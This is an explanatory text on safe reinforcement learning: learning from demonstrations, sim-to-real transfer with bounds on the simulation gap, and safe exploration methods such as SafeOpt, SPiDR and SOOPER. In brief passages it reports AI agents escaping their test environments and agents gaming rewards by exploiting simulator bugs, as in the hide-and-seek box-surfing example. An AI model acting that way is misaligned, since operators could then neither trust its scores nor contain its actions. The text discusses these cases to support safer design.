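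| Task | Demonstrations needed at first | After a change to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Go round a block by controlling velocity | 125 | 25 |
| Go through a narrow passage by controlling velocity | 50 | Not stated |
| Go round a block by controlling acceleration | No number tried was enough | 125 |

Agents given too few demonstrations began with a poor policy and often missed the goal. Their safe sets shrank as they learned from these failures, until they classed every move as unsafe and stayed at the starting point.

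Quessy and colleagues made a change called optimistic forgetting, which deletes the latest 25 episodes from the agent's memory if the reward has been too low. This keeps a path to the goal within the safe set, but some of the deleted failures may have been useful warnings. The method works only if the original records contain some successes.

The variety of the demonstrations mattered as well as their number. Quessy and colleagues compared sets of 200 demonstrations, half of them successes and half collisions. Demonstrations from a hand-written controller gave the faster start, but more varied ones, from an agent trained to produce different behaviours, led to a larger safe set after 50 episodes of practice.

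All these agents learned the limits of safety from collisions that someone had caused on purpose. When such a failure would be catastrophic, as in the clinic with one incubator, the designer has to use records from another machine or records of near misses.

### Replacing the recorded policy

An operator with a working policy may want a better one without the risk of getting a worse one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the operator choose a minimum level of performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. If the minimum is the performance of the policy that generated the data, the operator replaces that policy only when the data show, at the chosen confidence, that the new one is no worse.

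Repeating the procedure increases the risk of accepting a bad policy. The original paper said the chance of accepting at least one over k rounds was at most 2δ. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (2017), Thomas corrected this bound to kδ, which follows from Boole's inequality. With δ at 5 percent, the bound for ten rounds is therefore 50 percent instead of 10 percent.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced a widely used method, SPIBB, which changes the recorded policy only where there is enough data. Suppose an operator in a certain situation opens a valve a quarter of the way 60 percent of the time, halfway 30 percent of the time and fully 10 percent of the time. The records contain hundreds of examples of the quarter and half openings but only twelve of the full one. SPIBB leaves the full opening at 10 percent and gives the other 90 percent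 to whichever of the two well-recorded openings did better. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) showed that when the operator's percentages are unknown, the method can use an estimate from the records with little loss of performance.

A high confidence level is of little use if the guarantee also allows a large loss. In theory SPIBB needs so many examples of each action that users often pick a smaller number and calculate the possible loss afterwards. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) did this for Taxi, a simple simulated task whose standard version awards 20 points for a delivery. With a threshold of 200 examples and 95 percent confidence, the guarantee allowed the new policy to be about 2,895 points worse than the old one.

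Engelen and colleagues pooled the records of situations that share a cause, such as a slippery floor that affects every move across it. In some tasks, this reduced the amount of data needed by a factor of more than a hundred. But an error in the pooled estimate affects all of those situations, and the method's worst runs fell further below the recorded policy than those of ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold reduced the problem.

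A system that performs no worse than before can still be unsafe. In the valve example, SPIBB keeps opening the valve fully 10 percent of the time even if a full opening can burst a pipe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a shield, which removes actions whose worst-case risk is too high. To calculate that risk, the program estimates the probability of each outcome from the records, with a margin of error, and uses the worst values within the margins.

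These margins shrink slowly as records accumulate. If the designer allows a 0.1 percent chance that a particular estimate lies outside its margin, the formula gives a margin of about 19 percentage points for 100 records and 2 points for 10,000. A hundred uses of an action without an accident are therefore compatible with an accident rate of about 19 percent.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. It helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze, the average result of the worst 1 percent of runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it. The designer has to specify which states are unsafe and which outcomes are possible. The shield allowed a 20 percent risk in three of the tasks and 1 percent in Pacman, but it does not count risks already taken, so the risk over a whole run can exceed those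 limits. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones, and the guarantee does not cover that state.

Other recent methods also keep the old policy as a default. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses it wherever the new policy abstains. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method kept the rate of wrongly certified improvements at or below 5 percent. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues use data from a safe policy to decide, from the first moment of deployment, how far an untested policy may depart from it.

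### How far to trust the records

All of these methods depend on how safe the demonstrator was. A driver who makes a thousand trips without an accident could still, at 95 percent confidence, have an accident rate of up to 0.3 percent per trip. If a company copies that driver's policy, including any unsafe habits, into a fleet that makes 100,000 trips, the fleet could have 300 accidents.

Near misses make a record much more useful because they show both where danger begins and how somebody got away from it. They are also what people are most likely to leave out, either from embarrassment or because the logging system saves only completed runs. If a company deletes its failed runs, it may end up with records in which a reckless shortcut always works.

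A confidence level based on past records also assumes that conditions stay the same. It accounts for chance in which events were recorded, but not for a new pump, a colder winter or heavier traffic. The records may also omit something the demonstrator relied on. For example, a nurse may turn down an incubator because the baby looks flushed, while the log contains only the air temperature and the dial setting. A clone trained on that log would lack the information that prompted the change.

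Demonstrations shift the cold-start problem to people, who have prior knowledge to draw on. A learner driver already knows that cars are heavy and walls are hard, and sits beside an instructor with a second brake pedal. The first operators of a new machine have a manual, some knowledge of physics and accounts of other people's accidents. Records of what these people did seldom explain why, so an agent that learns from them inherits their caution only in the situations they met. Demonstrations are also unavailable for tasks that nobody has ever done.

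### Signs of failure

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends two checks before deployment. The designer first asks whether the records cover the relevant situations and actions well enough, and does not try to improve the policy if they do not. After training, the designer deploys the policy only if a calculated limit on its shortfall is small enough. Several other signs suggest that learning from records has gone wrong:

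- The policy predicts the demonstrator's actions well but fails at the whole task, which suggests compounding error.
- Further demonstrations do not reduce the number of failures, probably because they repeat situations that the learner already handles.
- The learner expects a much higher reward than any recorded run achieved, or prefers actions with few records.
- The guarantee permits a loss larger than anyone would accept.
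- The safe set shrinks during practice, or the agent stops moving.
- The situations that the agent meets look less and less like those in the records.

The designer can check for an inflated reward estimate or a loose guarantee before the agent acts. Drift away from the recorded situations shows up only once the agent is acting, so a fallback policy has to be ready before the first run. The fallback must also handle the unfamiliar state in which it takes over, which a second clone trained on the same records probably could not do.

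## Training in simulation before acting in the world

A simulator lets a learner experience unfamiliar and dangerous states without endangering anyone. A controller can burn out a simulated heating element ten thousand times and learn what happens beyond the safe settings, which careful demonstrators rarely show. Simulation is also fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) reports training robot policies on 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics card. A real robot taking 50 steps a second would need more than six weeks to take as many.

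Simulated failures are harmless only if the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside the test environment. A fall in a physics simulator only changes some numbers, but a software agent's test environment may be connected to a real mail server or payment system, where a mistake can send a real message or spend real money. Some test environments have failed to contain AI agents, so designers should check every outside connection before training starts.

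A simulator also has to resemble the real system closely enough to be useful, and Yang (2023) points out in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that no such simulator exists for many real-world problems. The difference between how a simulator and the real world respond to the same action is called the simulation gap. This gap can make a policy that is safe in simulation dangerous in reality, so a designer who wants a safe first action has to allow for it.

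### The procedure

The heater shows the usual steps:

1. Build the simulator. In this one, the element starts at 20 degrees, warms by a fixed amount for each setting of the dial, and burns out at 150 degrees.
2. Bound the simulation gap. The engineer doesn't know the exact amount per setting but is sure that it lies between 10 and 20 degrees.
3. Train the policy against every world within the bound. At 20 degrees per setting, setting 6 brings the element to 140 degrees and setting 7 to 160, so a policy that is safe in every world never goes above 6.
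4. Test the policy in simulated worlds that played no part in the training, including some just outside the bound.
5. Transfer the policy to the real heater, with a fallback policy ready.

If the real element warms by 25 degrees per setting, which is outside the bound, setting 6 brings it to 170 degrees and burns it out.

A robot has many more unknown numbers than a heater, which has one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of ways in which simulators simplify the world. They treat limbs as perfectly rigid, ignore the strength that motors lose as a battery runs down, and often move simulated people along fixed paths. The paper also notes that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting such errors. This makes them worse than random noise, because training searches for whatever scores well, and an error that makes a dangerous action look safe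 can raise that action's score.

Software agents have a simulation gap too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, describe it for language models that use tools such as booking systems. In tests, a tool may always respond at once, while a real one may time out or return an incomplete answer. They also cite error rates for the model Qwen3-Next-80B of 5.5 percent on requests in English and 46.5 percent on requests in Chinese. The models tested often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in values in the user's language that the tool could not accept. A developer who had tested Qwen3-Next-80B only in English would have underestimated its error rate for Chinese-speaking users by a factor of more than eight.

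### How a small gap grows

Total variation is a common measure of the gap between a simulator and reality. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For example, if a robot can only stay upright or fall, and its chance of falling in the next step is 0.0001 in the simulator and 0.0002 in reality, the total variation for that step is 0.0001.

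Now suppose that the total variation is at most e for every state and action. We can pair the random outcomes of a simulated run and a real run of the same policy, starting from the same state, so that if the runs have agreed so far, they also agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − e. They then agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H, and when they do, the real run fails only if the simulated one does. The probability of a real failure is therefore at most the simulated probability plus 1 − (1 − e)^H, and this added term is never more than H times e.

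With a simulated failure probability of 0.001, e = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, the simpler bound is 0.001 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.101, and the more exact bound is about 0.096. A policy that fails once in a thousand simulated runs may therefore fail in about one real run in ten, even though simulation and reality differ by no more than one part in ten thousand at any step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the more exact form and show that the simpler one is its straight-line approximation. They also describe two worlds that reach the limit. In one, the system stays in a good state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of slipping permanently into a bad state. If that chance is 0.0001, the system has about a 9.5 percent chance of slipping within 1,000 steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware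 Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that better guarantees will have to come from better ways of training simulators, since tightening the mathematics would gain little.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every discrepancy leads to failure. Many real policies correct small disturbances and do much better. But a designer who can rely only on this bound needs e to be at most one in a million to keep the gap from adding more than 0.001 to the risk over 1,000 steps. To show with 95 percent confidence that even one kind of discrepancy is that rare, the designer would need about three million real steps without seeing it.

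Total variation also works poorly for some systems. If the simulator predicts 20.00 degrees and the real heater always reaches 20.01, the total variation is 1, its maximum, because the two never agree exactly. For this reason, As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other, so an error of a hundredth of a degree counts as tiny.

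### Varying the simulator's parameters

Domain randomisation is the most common way to prepare a policy for the differences between simulation and the real world. The designer sets a range for each uncertain parameter, such as friction or mass, and trains one policy on many simulated worlds with values drawn from those ranges. The policy can't rely on any single value, so it tends to cope better when the real value differs from what the designer expected.

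The usual form scores a policy by its average result over the simulated worlds, so a policy can score well even if it fails disastrously in some of them. Suppose the heater's designer draws the warming per setting evenly from 10 to 20 degrees and allows burnouts in up to 15 percent of the simulated heaters. Setting 7 burns out every element that warms by more than about 18.6 degrees per setting. That is about 14 percent of the simulated heaters, which is under the limit, so setting 7 is permitted. If the real heater also warms by more than 18.6 degrees per setting, setting 7 will burn it out every time.

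Close simulators don't solve this. As and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to a rewarding but costly state with a probability of 51 percent in every simulated world, and the budget allows exactly that much. In the real world the probability is 52 percent, so the trained policy exceeds the budget. The same thing happens however small the difference is, because the policy uses up the whole budget in simulation and leaves no margin for error. (The violation shrinks with the difference, so the example disproves a guarantee without showing that the harm must be large.)

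Training across a wider range of simulator parameters may not help. In one simulated test, As and colleagues trained a race car with a simple model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it with a model that included them. They widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still broke its safety limit, probably because varying the throttle parameter could not make up for the missing tyre forces.

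### Adding pessimism with SPiDR

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", penalises behaviour that the simulator may be getting wrong. The program runs the policy in many randomised worlds, as before. At each step, it also calculates the next state in several other versions of the simulator and measures how much their predictions vary. It multiplies this variance by a weight, λ, and adds the result to the step's cost, or harm score. An ordinary learning algorithm then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its total penalised cost within the budget.

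The idea comes from a bound on the real cost, which is at most the average simulated cost plus γL/(1 − γ) times the average Wasserstein gap. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before, and L is the most that future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. If γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 99L, so small errors again add up over a long run. A penalty at least as large as the true gap term would guarantee that the real cost stays within the budget.

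Nobody knows the true gap between simulation and reality before the first deployment, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. The simulators' predictions can differ only because of what the designer has varied. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions may agree and all be wrong. The proof rules this out by assuming that the real world is close to the mixture of simulated ones.

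As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a real remote-controlled car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car's safety limit covered how hard it hit obstacles and whether it left the arena. The Go1's covered the number of steps on which any joint came too near the end of its range. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met both limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the real machines, while SPiDR met them in both settings. On the real car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the other policies often overshot the target.

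With another method, RAMU, the Go1 robot followed its commands in 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it never fell. RAMU was trained in a single simulated world with default settings, so it might have done better with domain randomisation. Each policy was tested in ten runs on the real Go1, and ten runs without a fall are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a fall rate of up to 26 percent.

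SPiDR also stayed within budget in all six simulated tasks, including the race car whose training model lacked tyre forces. As and colleagues varied the number of simulators used to measure disagreement in three tasks. Eight were enough, and using up to 32 added little training time. Reducing the budget during training is simpler, but it did not work on the real car. Even with a training budget of zero, the car exceeded its real limit because the learning algorithm could not find a policy that met the tighter budget.

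Choosing λ brings back part of the cold-start problem. As and colleagues start with a λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then reduce it over successive trials on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which the designer must judge from knowledge of the simulator. Lowering λ by trial is reasonable only if the harm is recoverable, such as a strained joint.

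### Practising exploration where mistakes are allowed

A simulator can also teach an agent how to explore before its task is known. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a policy called the guide in a controlled setting where safety violations are allowed. The guide gets no task reward. Instead, it gets a cost for unsafe events and a bonus for the distance it moves at each step, so it learns to cover a lot of ground while keeping the expected cost low. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task where violations are no longer acceptable.

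In the version that worked best, the student controls the robot in each run until the first unsafe event, and then the guide takes over until the run ends. The student also earns a bonus for acting as the guide would, and this bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer.

Yang and colleagues compared the method with others on three simulated navigation tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. The method stayed within the safety limit throughout the student's training. The only other method that did so had help from an expert policy already trained on the task itself. Agents that practised in the controlled setting and then simply continued learning on the new task broke the limit. A version of the student that collected all its own data also broke it, but only early in training. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student learned the task less well.

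The guide takes over only after something unsafe has happened. This works when the safety limit allows a few scrapes, but it would be too late if the first unsafe event were a fall down a lift shaft. The safety proof also assumes that every action has the same expected future cost in the controlled setting as in the real one, so it assumes that no simulation gap affects safety. The experiments could not test this assumption against reality, because their "real" tasks were simulated too.

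*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) also recommends transferring exploration, but for a different reason. A simulator may be too inaccurate to produce a policy that solves the real task, yet accurate enough to produce policies that collect informative data. Using these policies can greatly reduce the amount of real data needed, but it does not by itself make collecting the data safe.

### Where can the bound come from?

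All this depends on a bound on the simulation gap, but measuring the gap takes real data, which is missing at a cold start. If the designer had enough data to be sure of the bound, much of the problem would already be solved. There are several replies to this objection, but each covers only part of the gap.

Engineers can use physical knowledge to derive a bound without any runs. For example, they can weigh a robot, look up the strength of its motors and work out how fast it could possibly accelerate. This works well when they know which quantities matter but are uncertain of their values. It does not cover effects that nobody thought to include, such as the missing tyre forces.

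Harmless test runs can directly measure the gap between a simulator and reality. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods that learn from real trials, usually fewer than 25, which behaviours a simulator predicts well. Simulators tend to be accurate for slow, stable gaits and inaccurate for fast ones, so these methods choose slow gaits. A designer who wants a fast gait has to test one, and that test may not be harmless. Similarly, telling apart the two kinds of heating element that behave identically up to setting 5 requires a test at a higher setting, which may not be harmless either.

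If a safe policy is already running, its data can remove the need to bound the gap between simulation and reality. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, train each new policy in simulation and then estimate its real cost from records of the old one. Suppose the old policy opens a valve fully 10 percent of the time and the new one would do so 30 percent of the time. Each recorded full opening then gets a weight of three. The weights for successive actions multiply, so the estimate becomes unreliable if the policies differ much over a long run. The new policy replaces the old one only if a cautious upper estimate of its cost is within the limit.

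Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed total risk of wrongly approving a policy among all the tests they will ever run. In their experiments, this total was 7.5 percent, with another 2.5 percent for the chance that the starting policy was unsafe. They tried the method on three tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators, using a second simulator to stand in for reality. The method kept to its risk limit and earned more reward than SPiDR. A bad simulator increased the amount of data it needed but did not weaken the guarantee. However, it needed up to 10 million steps of data on the larger tasks, and conditions had to stay the same. It also needs a safe policy to start from, which it cannot provide.

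Data from similar systems are often the only real data available before the first run. For example, As and colleagues rely on such evidence when they point to simulators that have already produced working policies for several other robots. The designer must then argue that the new system is similar enough and that the old records contain the details that matter.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that one missing detail can completely change the conclusion of a safety assessment. It considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. An assessor begins 90 percent confident that the monitor makes fewer than about one error in 9 billion decisions. The calculation uses the least favourable beliefs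 consistent with that confidence and a few other stated assumptions.

Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without an error, which raises the assessor's confidence in a certain error limit to 95 percent. It then makes one error, and confidence drops. The number of further error-free decisions needed to restore it depends on what the assessor knows:

| What the assessor knows | Further error-free decisions needed |
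|---|---|
| That an error occurred, but not which kind | About 10 billion |
| Which kind it was, and that neither kind can be rarer than some minimum | About 10 trillion |
| Which kind it was, and only that the two kinds together cannot be rarer than some minimum | No number is enough |

The less detailed record leads to the more optimistic conclusion. A very good monitor might almost never miss a danger, so that nearly all its rare errors are false alarms. One missed danger would then be strong evidence that a monitor isn't very good. If the log records only that an error occurred, the assessor never sees that evidence. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible mix of errors and using the lowest resulting confidence. The missing detail made no difference when the records contained no errors.

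Their example uses the monitor's own records. Records from an older car may lack the same detail and may come from different roads, sensors and software. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only between major software updates or changes in driving conditions, unless the analysis allows for the change. Using data from last year's model involves such a change, so the company's analysis would have to allow for it.

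### Signs that a simulator is misleading

A simulator that almost never predicts failure deserves suspicion, especially if it learned from records without failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, none of which included a fall. The simulators were accurate on recordings held back for testing. New policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2 percent of simulated runs, but in all 80 runs of a physics-based test. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that worked, and a designer can measure this distance before trying a policy on a robot.

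Another warning sign is an agent that succeeds by doing something physically impossible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and walls. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes to get past the hiders' forts, which worked only because of an error in the physics engine. Each time the researchers corrected an error like this, the agents found others. The seekers' scores alone would not have revealed the problem, so it is worth watching recordings of the best runs.

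Testing a policy in a second, differently built simulator is an easy check before transfer to the real world. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) moved a drone policy to a more detailed simulator and compared how far the drone intruded into the space around obstacles. The deepest intrusion rose from an average of 0.1 millimetres to 18.8, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to allow for this. Two simulators can share an error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

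Some safety problems appear only on the real machine. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that after transfer from simulation, a robot arm may still place objects accurately but press harder than its force limit allows, or still avoid collisions but with less room to recover than before. A count of completed tasks would not reveal either problem. On the first real runs, the designer should compare forces, distances and reaction times with the simulator's predictions, and stop when they diverge, even if the robot is still completing its tasks.

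## Exploring outward from actions already known to be safe

However good the demonstrations and the simulator are, the learner eventually has to try something on the real machine that nobody has done before. The most careful approach is to start with an action known to be safe and use each result to certify that actions slightly further from the starting point are safe too.

Suppose a heater's element must not exceed 80 degrees. Setting 2 gives 40 degrees, and the manufacturer guarantees that each unit on the dial raises the temperature by at most 10 degrees. Four more units can add at most 40 degrees, so the controller can certify every setting up to 6 as safe before trying any above 2.

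At setting 6 the thermometer reads 60 degrees, well below the worst case of 80. At no more than 10 degrees per unit, the remaining 20 degrees allow two more units, so the safe set now extends to 8. At setting 8 the thermometer reads 74, and the remaining 6 degrees extend the safe set by only 0.6 of a unit, to 8.6. In general, if the temperature at setting x is T, all settings up to x + (80 − T)/10 are safe. The steps shrink as the element gets hotter, so the controller approaches the limit without crossing it.

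Measurement error makes the steps smaller. If the thermometer may be off by 2 degrees either way, the true temperature could be 62 when it reads 60, and the safe set extends only to 7.8. A reading of 78 does not extend the safe set at all, because the element may already be at 80. Averaging several readings helps if the errors are random, but not if the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too low.

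A wrong slope is much more dangerous. If each unit really adds 25 degrees, the true limit is setting 3.6, and the first expansion, to setting 6, heats the element to 140 degrees and destroys it. A controller that stopped at setting 3 on the way would have read 65 degrees, above the maximum of 50 expected under its assumption, and could have turned back in time. Small steps are therefore worth taking even when they seem unnecessary from the calculation, because they test the slope. They would not help if the temperature rose gently up to setting 5 and then jumped.

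### SafeOpt

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into a general algorithm called SafeOpt, which searches for the decision with the highest reward while trying only decisions whose reward stays above a safety threshold. One of their applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where the right arrangement of electrodes helps recovery and a wrong one is often painful.

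SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, to predict the results of settings it has not tried. Before any readings, the distribution covers a wide range of curves of a certain smoothness. Each reading makes the curves that pass far from it less probable. The distribution then gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at every setting, and an uncertainty band extends a chosen number of standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The band is narrow near the readings and widens away from them. How fast it widens depends on the kernel, a function that specifies how closely the results at two settings should agree, given the distance between them.

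The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the uncertainty band from all readings so far.
2. Take the lower edge of the band at a safe decision and subtract the most that the reward could fall on the way to an untried one. If the result is still above the threshold, add the untried decision to the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, mark the decisions that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set.
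4. Try the marked decision with the widest band and record the result.

Step 2 repeats the heater calculation, using the edge of the band instead of the thermometer reading. The signs are reversed because a low reward is dangerous here, whereas a high temperature was dangerous there. Step 3 matters because the decisions at the edge of the safe set are often poor. Sui and colleagues also tried a version that always chose the most promising safe decision, but it sometimes failed to explore the edge and got stuck with a mediocre result.

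If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ every decision that SafeOpt tries is safe, and after enough rounds it finds one nearly as good as the best it could safely reach. Sui and colleagues tested it on film ratings and on muscle responses recorded from rats with spinal injuries. Given a viewer's top rating for *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt first suggested *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, and its first four suggestions all scored above the threshold. An algorithm with no safety rule fell below the threshold on its fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. SafeOpt also rarely made an unsafe choice with the rat data. However, Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations, and nobody has such a record for a completely new treatment.

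A Gaussian process also becomes slow as readings accumulate, because the computation grows with the cube of their number. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. In a simulation of a robot arm with seven joints, their version had explored about as much of the safe region as SafeOpt after 410 episodes, with far less computation.

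### Safe regions that the learner cannot reach

A pump may vibrate dangerously at speeds between 40 and 50 but run smoothly, and more efficiently, at 60. A learner that starts at 20 will work its way up to just below 40 and stop there. Any reading that could certify 60 under the slope rule would also certify 45, because 45 is closer than 60 to every speed the learner has tried. Since 45 is dangerous, a correct slope bound will never certify either speed.

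Sui and colleagues show that no learner with the same knowledge as SafeOpt can establish that a decision beyond the gap is safe. They therefore judge SafeOpt against the best decision it can reach. A claim that such a method "converges to the optimum" refers only to the optimum on the side of the gap where it started.

More knowledge can solve the problem. For example, if the manufacturer has safely run the same pump at 60, the learner can start from two safe speeds and explore outward from both. Baumann and colleagues also mention variants of SafeOpt that attempt a wider search. Such a search tries actions not known to be safe, so it is safe only with a fallback that can end a trial before it does harm.

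Even with two starting points, the pump has to pass through the dangerous speeds to get from one to the other. SafeOpt cannot represent this because it treats each trial as separate from the one before.

### SOOPER: exploring within a budget of harm

A robot's actions change its situation, and its policy may contain thousands of adjustable numbers, while SafeOpt can handle only a few. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) for this harder case. The algorithm lets the learner explore but switches to a fallback policy before the budget of harm runs out. The fallback comes from a simulator or from past records.

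SOOPER needs a model that predicts the next situation from the current situation and action, and gives a range of uncertainty around each prediction. The model must be calibrated, meaning that its ranges contain the truth as often as they should. The proof requires the ranges to contain the truth for all situations and actions at once, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the experiments, the model is a group of neural networks, and the range is wide wherever their predictions disagree.

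The program uses this model to make a pessimistic estimate of the expected harm if the robot takes the learner's proposed action now and follows the fallback policy for the rest of the run. Finding the worst world within the model's range would take too much computation, so the program uses the central prediction and adds a penalty to the harm at each step, in proportion to the model's uncertainty there. If the penalty is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the true worst case.

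Before every action, the program adds the harm already done in this run to the pessimistic cost. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the learner's action. If the total reaches the budget, the robot follows the fallback policy. With a budget of 10, a robot that has spent 4 units and faces a pessimistic cost of 5 may proceed, because the total is 9. A robot that has spent 6 and faces 5 may not, because the total is 11. (The real calculation also counts later harm slightly less than earlier harm.)

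An action that passes one check should leave the fallback usable at the next. When the robot went ahead at 4 plus 5, the 5 already included switching to the fallback right after the action, so the fallback could be expected to finish the run within the budget from wherever that action led. A particular run may still exceed 10, since the guarantee covers the average over runs.

The learner improves by practising inside the model, where it can try anything. A practice run ends as soon as the real robot would have switched to the fallback, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there. It therefore does better by finding a rewarding route that never triggers the switch. It also earns a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. Data from those places narrow the model's range, which gives the robot more freedom. For example, if the pessimistic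 cost of the rejected action falls from 5 to 3, the robot can take it even with 6 units already used.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. For each task, they trained the fallback under altered dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks and did at least as well as every other method that also stayed within it. The researchers measured harm as an average, normally over 128 runs, so these results do not show how bad the worst run was.

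In another test, Wendl and colleagues trained a cautious policy entirely on records from a simulated navigation task. The records contained 2 million transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the situation that followed. A machine that records 60 transitions a second would need more than nine hours to collect that many. Starting from this policy, SOOPER again met the constraint and obtained more reward than the methods it was compared with.

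They also trained a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car started with a policy they had trained in a simulator and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. They repeated the experiment five times. The car's reward roughly doubled, and its measured cost met the constraint throughout learning.

The proof rests on assumptions stronger than these experiments can confirm. The fallback must meet the budget in every world that the initial model allows, and it must limit further harm wherever it takes over. A policy that drives safely from the starting line may not limit harm if it takes over in the middle of a skid. The designer must also know how quickly outcomes, rewards and costs can change with the situation and the action, and the robot must be reset after every run.

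Even if all this holds, the budget limits only expected harm. That is acceptable when a toy car might hit a row of tyres, but not when a car is driving among pedestrians. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems for later work: learning without resets, and ensuring with high probability that the robot avoids particular states.

The uncertainty penalty required by the proof can be too large to be practical. Suppose the highest cost per step and the highest kernel value are both 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the state consists of four numbers. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model's range is two standard deviations on either side. The proof's formula then gives a penalty weight of 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would add almost 6 units at each step and use up a budget of 10 in two steps, so the fallback would be in control nearly all the time. A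 designer can choose a smaller weight to let the learner act, but the proof does not cover that choice.

### Certifying whole policies or single states

SOOPER grew out of *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers. ActSafe starts with a set of policies known to be safe. It adds a new policy if the worst-case cost of one already in the set, plus a penalty for the difference between the two policies, fits within the budget. This resembles SafeOpt, with whole policies in place of dial settings.

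ActSafe explores first and pursues the task later. For a fixed number of episodes, it runs whichever safe policy will take the robot where the model's predictions are most uncertain. With the heater, this would mean trying informative settings for a while, however uncomfortable the room became. Wendl and colleagues object that performance can be arbitrarily poor during this period, which is why SOOPER explores and works on the task at the same time.

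The penalty for differences between policies grows with the square of the episode's length. In an episode of 100 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step, the penalty is at least 10 units of cost even if switching policies shifts the next position by only a thousandth of the noise's standard deviation. Certifying policies one at a time would be very slow, so As and colleagues use a more practical version for difficult tasks. They report that it had far fewer violations than other methods on tasks with camera images, which is a weaker result than having none.

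Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aimed for no violations at all. To achieve this, a learner has to avoid more than the unsafe states themselves. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour five metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action can now prevent the crash. Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS, guards against such states with a barrier certificate, which is a function that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

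- The number is zero or more at the start.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.
- If it is zero or more now, it is also zero or more in every next state that the model considers possible under the current policy.

If a robot starts in the region where the numbers are zero or more and follows the policy, it will then never leave that region, provided the model's range contains the truth. CRABS uses a neural network as the certificate and trains it by searching for states that break the third condition. When the robot collects data, it considers several exploratory actions and takes one that keeps it inside the region. If none does, it takes the certified policy's action. The program then updates the model, the certificate and the policy, and the region gradually grows.

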